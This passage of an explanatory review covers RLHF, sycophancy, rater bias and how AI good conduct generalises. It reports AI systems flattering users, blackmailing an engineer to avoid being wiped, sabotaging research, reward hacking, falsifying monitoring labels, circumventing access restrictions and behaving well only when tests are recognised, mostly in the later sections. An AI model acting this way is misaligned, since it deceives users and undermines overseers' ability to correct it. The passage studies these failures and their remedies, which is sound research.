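π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive, which makes likely answers even more likely. In an invented example, the base model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the probabilities become about 95%, 4% and 0.4%. The second and third jokes nearly disappear even if no rater dislikes them.

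The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public dataset, using only pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but some of the effect may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

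The proposed remedy is a change of prompt. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
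| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for nearly all the improvement that *Verbalized Sampling* reports. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that requesting probabilities worked no better overall than asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with the request for probabilities. Still, both methods show that much of the variety survives training and that a user can get some of it back.

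### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In the existing comparisons they analysed, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also found that people and reward models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one, and that optimising for the reward model's score sometimes made answers less truthful.

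Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. When a user states a false belief, the model's possible answers either agree with the user or correct them. In the ideal case, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for the agreeing answers, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With a strong penalty, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards, but with a weak one, a few very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome.

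For example, suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 5. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.5. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with β at 10 lowers the rate of agreement to 49%. Training with β at 1 raises it to 85%, and almost all of those agreeing answers are the charming ones. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected training to reduce sycophancy.

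The researchers also measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the others it made sycophancy rarer. The proportions could differ for answers that a model writes without instructions to agree or disagree.

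Raters may choose agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as users do when they rate their own chats.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

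The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press beneath answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI says users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

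The tests before release had the same weakness as the training, because they relied partly on whether people liked the model's answers, which can't show whether they liked them for the wrong reasons. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

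OpenAI published no results from training the model without the thumbs-up reward, so its account doesn't establish how much that reward contributed. The account is still unusually detailed evidence from a major developer, and in it OpenAI admits that releasing the model was the wrong decision. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when other measurements look good.

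### Where the habit begins

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that sycophancy comes only partly from raters, so changing the comparisons may not be enough to fix it. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They measured separately how strongly the model preferred its own answer to the one a user suggested and how much the suggestion reduced that preference. Earlier studies had often combined the two. The model switches to the user's answer only if the reduction is larger than the initial preference.

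A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" influenced every base model when it came before the question. The base models already gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources and made the lead of the models' first choice over their second 2 to 20 times as large. A finished assistant may therefore change its answer less often simply because it is more confident, and it will keep its wrong answers too.

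The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally sure. The finished assistants dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain. If the user named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

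The habit was present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons, so raters' comparisons can't be its only source. In Tülu 3, it was strongest at that stage and then declined, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues tested mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so larger models or ones that reason before answering may behave differently.

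Comparisons can also pass on sycophantic agreement without a human rater. Model-made comparisons raised the smaller Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%. Many of them paired a larger model's answer with a smaller model's, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training only on these pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

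A reviewer could have found almost no sign of the problem in the data. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the sycophantic behaviour. DPO's loss favours whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the two models' answers apparently differed in many small ways connected with sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate of sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did.

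### What reduces sycophancy?

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is:

λ = β log(average exp(reward/β) of agreeing answers / average exp(reward/β) of corrections)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example of the charming answers, with β at 1, a penalty of about 1.8 points would bring the rate of agreement back down from 85% to its starting level of 50%. The charming answers would still be the most likely form of agreement. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

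The proof leaves practical problems unsolved. The training program has to detect agreement, including the polite, half-stated kind, and determine whether the user is wrong, or it would penalise the model for agreeing with people who are right. The model might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal penalty in a full training run, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by penalising agreement when choosing the best of several answers. Even if the minimal penalty worked perfectly, it would only prevent sycophancy from increasing, and the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models would remain.

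Filtering the data is less promising. In the Olmo 3 experiments, removing up to 60,000 of the comparisons that seemed most responsible for sycophancy had little effect. Swapping the labels greatly reduced sycophancy, but it also trained the model to prefer the answers of a much weaker model. Choosing different models to write the answers looks more practical. Tülu 3's original comparisons, which came from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy. Replacing their answers with those of the Olmo 3 pair more than doubled sycophancy.

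Another approach is to tell raters what to look for. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI's contractors now check that ChatGPT's answers are not too sycophantic. This should help with obvious flattery, but a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief won't notice that the model has endorsed it. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and the later results mostly support them. Yao and colleagues found some models that resisted unsupported objections or distinguished well between good and bad sources, but none that did everything they wanted.

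### Forty people and one score

Even an honest, attentive rater has opinions that other people don't share. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors were mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to equate the contractors' preferences with human values in general. The reward models mostly learned preferences that these contractors had in common, but that is little evidence of how well the model would suit other people, such as retired farmers in Kenya.

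The contractors also disagreed among themselves in more than a quarter of cases. The raters whom OpenAI hired only to check the results, without a screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6%). To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it usually couldn't see where contractors disagreed or tell whether an unusual choice was a slip or a considered opinion. A rough calculation, which assumes that every comparison is equally contentious, suggests that a contractor sides with the majority about 84% of the time. A single judgement would then record the minority's choice in about one comparison in six. A majority vote of three raters would reduce this to about one in fourteen, at three times the cost.

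### Opinions and countries

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. Base models tended to resemble people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

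One of those models also expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, more agreement than any large group of real people would show. One would expect this if training had exaggerated a majority opinion, as in the example of the compliments. But the study can't show that raters caused it, because OpenAI also chose the demonstrations and wrote the instructions. A model's answers to a poll may also differ from the advice it gives users.

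To include a wider range of people, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created the PRISM dataset. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Each person also filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, so researchers can link a rating to the kind of person who gave it. People from different backgrounds raised different topics, and the ranking of the models depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted.

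PRISM is better than InstructGPT's data for showing who disagrees with whom. But its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, which is far too few to represent most of them. Participants also rated answers to their own prompts, so they knew what they had meant, while InstructGPT's contractors had to guess. But if Shapira and colleagues are right, participants may favour answers that agree with the prompt's writer more than a stranger would.

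### Should developers average the disagreement away?

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. There are good reasons to accept this. Much disagreement between raters comes from carelessness or chance, and averaging reduces it. Raters also share many preferences, such as for answers that address the question. Finally, a company needs a default for users it knows nothing about, and one based on many people is less arbitrary than one based on a few.

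Averaging ratings works badly when raters really disagree. Suppose 55% of raters slightly prefer an answer about a funeral when it includes a joke, and 45% find the joke deeply hurtful. The answer with the joke still gets the higher score, because ordinary comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel. Optimisation can then make the model joke in almost every such answer. *Verbalized Sampling* cites Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who argue that one reward model can't adequately represent diverse preferences, and Xiao and colleagues (2024), who found that training with a KL penalty tends to amplify majority preferences.

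After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and promised to let them choose between several personalities. This makes sense for tone and length but is a poor way to handle facts, since a user who holds a false belief might well choose the personality that agrees with it. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. A developer could reasonably learn each group's preferences separately for matters of taste, but someone still has to decide which questions are matters of taste.

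### Raters who use AI or choose the worst answer

All of this assumes that the recorded choices are the raters' own. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI to do the work. One contractor said people lose their jobs for it "all the time". Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it bans language models for such work and removes anyone it catches using one.

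Cox also saw internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. The instructions describe detection software as unreliable and forbid reviewers to use it or to tell contractors what made their work look AI-generated.

The interviews and documents are good evidence that contractors use AI despite the ban and that employers dismiss people for it, but they can't show how common this AI use is. Reviewers who judge by style will miss careful cheats and may accuse innocent people, so even a full count of dismissals would not give the true rate of cheating. Cox granted the contractors anonymity because they weren't allowed to speak to the press, and that anonymity makes their accounts harder for others to check.

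A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for "various AI companies", told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Cox doesn't say that OpenAI was one of those companies. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. One person's statement shows that sabotage is possible, and perhaps that the checks on it are weak, but it isn't evidence of a movement among raters or of damage to any particular model.

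The arithmetic supports that doubt, at least for isolated saboteurs. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer the better of two answers, which puts its score 1.39 points ahead. If 1% of the choices come from saboteurs who reverse their honest judgement, the lead falls to 1.35, and at 10% it falls to 1.05. The better answer stays ahead until half of the choices are reversed. Sabotage would matter more on specialised topics with only a few raters, where one person might supply most of the data.

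Undisclosed AI use could do more harm than random choices made at the same rate, because the errors may all favour the same things. Random choices weaken every preference in the data a little, while raters who consult the same chatbot would add its preferences, perhaps including one for long or agreeable answers. The reward model couldn't distinguish these from human preferences. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't expose the problem, since raters who copy the same chatbot will agree unusually often.

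## Does good conduct taught in chat carry over to other situations?

Even honest and careful raters can only judge the answers that a developer shows them. A finished model gets requests unlike any the raters saw, and it may work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a command line. Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they depend on the model to apply what it learned from its training examples.

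### Instructions in other languages

InstructGPT provided some early evidence that what a model learns in training can carry over to other situations. Its training data was almost entirely in English and contained very little code. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip judgements they lacked the expertise to make, although contractors sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the largest model reliably answered questions about code and could follow instructions in other languages, such as a request in French for a story about a frog. They concluded that it had learned a fairly general notion of following instructions. This would be valuable because having people supervise a model on every task would cost far too much.

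"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" gives examples of InstructGPT following instructions in other languages and answering questions about code, both of which were rare in its fine-tuning data. The paper does not measure this effect, and it reports that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 could already write French and read code, so only the habit of doing what the prompt asks had to carry over.

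That is probably one of the easier habits to carry over, because the prompt describes what the user wants. It is harder for a model to learn to refrain from something nobody has mentioned.

### An agent reads the company's email

Anthropic uses fictional dilemmas called honeypots, which tempt the model to misbehave, to test whether good conduct carries over. In the best-known one, the model handles email for a company and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, the person responsible, is having an affair. Nobody suggests threatening him, but some models blackmail him to stop the wipe. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

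A longer post with the same title, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills caused it as a side effect, or the safety training left a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data for good conduct was ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat. They suggest that in the blackmail scenario, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories.

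To look for the cause of the misconduct, Anthropic trained a smaller model with a scaled-down version of its post-training that focused on alignment data. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and levelled off early. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. The experiment is weaker evidence about training for other skills, because it left out most of that training.

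Two other experiments support the idea that the model was falling back on pretraining. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Under the persona selection model, this would mean that training had improved the character called Claude more than it had changed the model's expectations of AIs in general. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before giving it ordinary chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misconduct in the honeypots.

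### Safe actions, reasons and advice

The most obvious remedy was to demonstrate the right behaviour in similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and respond to them, and used another model to check that it had not misbehaved. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the safe transcripts. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's own preference model worked even worse, perhaps because that model also scored conduct poorly in such situations.

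The next version kept the same kind of scenario but changed how the model explained itself. When generating the responses, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt that told the model, for example, to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it.

Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. Without the added instruction, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, but spends most of its answer on the rival's faults and its own goals. With the instruction, an AI in a different scenario refuses to alter performance data because that would falsify records, and decides to say openly that the performance measure is unfair and object through the proper channels. Both AIs behave safely, but the second gives reasons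 that would apply to many other decisions.

In the last approach, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without a person's approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the software act alone only when the effects are small and easy to reverse. Nothing in the conversation threatens the AI or gives it an opportunity to act.

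| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Safe behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Safe behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. This result depended on the final step of producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Chat data can therefore change how a model behaves as an agent, but 3 million tokens of ordinary good advice would probably have done very little.

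The effect also shows in the model's explanations. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often called it a grey area and argued that their goal justified it. In one response after the training, the model considered five options, including exposing the affair and questioning the schedule, and decided to let the wipe go ahead because the company's leaders had properly approved it.

These experiments used demonstrations written by a model, so they don't show whether human trainers could produce the same effect. They do suggest that trainers should explain their decisions, because a refusal without an explanation doesn't teach the model the reasons behind it.

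In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the setting of the safety training. The original reinforcement learning data consisted mostly of harmful requests in plain chats. They kept the users' messages but added more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) and descriptions of software tools, which were never useful for the task. With these additions, misconduct in the honeypots fell somewhat faster during training. Perhaps the model's good conduct had depended partly on the conversation looking like a simple chat, and even unused tools helped to reduce that dependence.

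### Two principles behind the same answers

One possible reason thousands of examples of good behaviour teach so little is that demonstrations show what to do but leave open which principle to follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example about cheese. Suppose a developer wants a model to favour things that ordinary people can afford, but all the demonstrations are about cheese, and in one of them the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. That choice fits a preference for affordable things, but it also fits a preference for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

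Now a user asks the model to choose between $300 boots made in Maine and $40 boots from Vietnam. (The boots and the numbers below are invented.) A model that favours affordable things should pick the Vietnamese boots, and one that favours American things should pick the pair from Maine. The cheese data can't settle which it will be. If both principles start out equally likely and each would lead to choosing cream cheese 95% of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

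P(affordable | cream cheese) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

The probability is still 0.5, and a thousand more demonstrations of this kind would not change it. What the model does about the boots therefore depends on which principle it favoured before fine-tuning.

Model spec midtraining is meant to change this starting point by training the model, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on synthetic documents about how it should behave and why. (A model spec is a developer's written description of the behaviour it wants.) Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took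 more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on misconduct by agents. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of shutdown can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, but in the tests the model ran a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

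| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misconduct | Qwen3-32B misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents greatly reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning achieved most of the reduction on their own. When the researchers increased the number of demonstrations, up to a maximum of 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents. So enough demonstrations with reasoning may make up for leaving a principle unstated, at least on this test. The documents' clearest advantage was that the models needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as many demonstrations for similar results.

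The spec's wording also mattered. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other dividing the rules into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

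Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and then on synthetic chats that demonstrated them. The chat stage instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

### One example in fifty

When two principles both fit nearly all the training data, the few examples that fit only one can determine which the model learns. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One principle is to follow a charter, which gives priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year among those skilled enough for the voyage. The charter never mentions money. The other is to hire the cheapest crew.

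Researchers trained a large open model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter's choice of crew was always the cheapest. When they tested the model on voyages where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, it followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the demonstrations (2%) replaced by ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to hire the cheapest crew.

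Bayes' rule makes it less surprising that so little data could undo 190 million tokens. Suppose the charter starts with a probability of 90%, and that a charter-follower would hire the cheapest crew against the rules 5% of the time, while a profit-seeker would do it 95% of the time. One conflicting example reduces the charter's probability to 32%, and a second reduces it to about 2%. The other 8,028 demonstrations favour neither principle. Of the two rules, only hiring the cheapest crew fits every demonstration. The real model changed less than this calculation implies, which is consistent with Marks and colleagues' view that fine-tuning is not strictly a matter of updating probabilities.

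Human data could easily contain such a minority. If one contractor in fifty consistently rewards getting the job done over following the rules, and the rest of the data never makes the two conflict, that contractor's examples might matter far more than their number suggests. However, the study did not test human data, and random mistakes by many raters would not all favor the same behavior.

Baines and colleagues also looked at rules that the documents described but the demonstrations never used. Five of the charter's seven clauses appeared in both, and the models learned these fully even without the documents. For the other two, adding the documents raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53% and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described these clauses without giving examples of anyone following them. This is a problem for the method's most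 ambitious use, teaching behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

These experiments used one simple task and mostly a single training run for each setting, and Baines and colleagues expect developers to have better methods than the public ones used here. But other work has also produced negative results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well. A second version trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither kind. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions on closely related subjects. After training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, however, the three versions did about equally well on average in tests of agents.

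OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training, so this was a test of documents without demonstrations of good conduct. Li and colleagues found that documents and demonstrations worked best together. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, though that training was aimed at harmlessness. Neither result contradicts OpenAI's. A developer who trains a model heavily on coding after it has learned good conduct would have more reason to worry about OpenAI's finding.

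### Good in chat, bad at work

A model can also learn to behave well in chat and badly elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tricking a program's tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models that learned this in coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, much like the models trained on insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, after which the models behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

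For a developer this may be worse than no effect, because the chat tests now look fine. Similarly, in the charter experiment, the model with 2% conflicting examples knew the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the model that followed them. Baines and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues (2026), who deliberately trained a model to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get a reward but looked normal in chat tests. Raters who read only chat answers would have no reason to give any of these models a lower score.

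Training on conversations can also improve a model's conduct in other situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of synthetic conversations to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The conversations tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, often under pressure. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training without them on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful behaviour by agents. Training on conversations about health alone also reduced reward hacking and deception in tests unrelated to health.

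This result is probably the best evidence that good conduct can spread the way bad conduct did after training on insecure code. The 53 evaluations mix chat and agentic tests, so the total doesn't show how much of the improvement was in agentic tests. The conversations were much more demanding than the harmful requests in older safety data. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data was similarly demanding, which may be why both datasets worked.

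OpenAI also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. The model's conduct outside medicine declined much less than that of a comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection. Persistence can also be a problem, since some undesirable behaviours that researchers trained into models survived later safety training.

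### Does a good score mean a change of motive?

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. A sceptic could object that Anthropic has improved the test result without improving the model. The cheese problem applies to tests as well as training, because a model that cares about honesty will get the same score as one that has only learned not to blackmail people in stories about shutdowns.

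Some of Anthropic's own results support the objection. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test, so Sonnet's near-zero blackmail rate and Haiku's perfect score are weak evidence that good conduct carries over to other situations. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5, in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

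The evidence is stronger for the later models, which did not train on those scenarios. The advice conversations look nothing like the blackmail test, and the model trained on them also did best in a broader automated assessment of misconduct. The experimental models can't have remembered the scenario from pretraining either, because Anthropic pretrained them before publishing it.

However, the training data and the test were not completely separate. To generate the advice data, the researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests. They also tried many datasets and compared them on the honeypots. Using a test to choose a dataset can make that dataset look somewhat better than it is, even if it contains no examples from the test. The fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be explained by this alone, but the broader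 assessment deserves more weight than the perfect scores.

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. OpenAI's post on midtraining warns that documents about alignment might make models better at noticing evaluations without making them behave better. Asking the model about its values doesn't settle the question. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on constitution documents, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained in Opus 4.5.

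A more informative test makes good conduct more expensive. In the charter experiment, Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter required. The model trained without conflicting examples kept choosing that crew at about the same rate, while the model trained with 2% conflicting examples abandoned the charter more often as the price rose. The test distinguished two models whose statements in chat were almost the same, though it doesn't directly reveal a motive.

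Evidence from outside the familiar tests is less reassuring than the perfect scores. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. It admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious, and said that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that more alignment training reduced the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, which was one of the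 faults involved.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder cases: Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. These cases had very little effect on anyone. None of them involves threatening a person to avoid being shut down, so a perfect score on the blackmail test would not have predicted them.

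## What do people still write and judge now that models produce training data?

Models now do much of the work that InstructGPT's contractors did in 2022, although people still supply some of the material for nearly every task. For example, Claude wrote the advice conversations that reduced blackmail and other misconduct in Anthropic's experiments, but people chose the subject and the document that the answers had to fit.

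### From 175 tasks to 52,000

An early attempt to automate the writing used GPT-3 itself. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one example. GPT-3, still only a base model, then extended the list in four steps:

1. GPT-3 reads eight instructions from the list, six by people and two of its own, and writes new ones.
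2. It decides whether each new instruction asks for a classification, such as labelling a tweet positive or negative.
3. It writes an example, with an input if the task needs one and then an answer. For classifications it picks the label first and writes an input to fit. In the usual order it favoured one label, so a task about spotting grammar mistakes got mostly correct sentences.
4. A program removes instructions that overlap too much with existing ones, tasks involving images, and examples that give different answers to the same input. The remaining tasks join the list, and the process starts again.

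This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own examples raised its score on a test of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. On 252 more practical requests, the fine-tuned GPT-3 gave acceptable answers about 5 percentage points less often than that InstructGPT model.

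GPT-3 can't have learned many new facts from its own writing, so it probably learned mainly to treat an instruction as something to carry out. Improving the answers helped more than adding examples. Results nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions, but performance rose by 10 points when a later InstructGPT model rewrote all the answers. That model had trained on human feedback, so the improved data still depended indirectly on human work. Wang and colleagues also expected most of the benefit to go to common kinds of request, and warned that the process could amplify GPT-3's biases.

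### Sixteen principles instead of raters

*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and the model writes that hacking invades privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking. The software repeats this cycle four times, drawing at random from 16 written principles. Anthropic then fine-tuned a base model on the original requests and the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers.

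The resulting model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A judge model read the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the training label. If the judge gives answer A a probability of q, the reward model's loss is:

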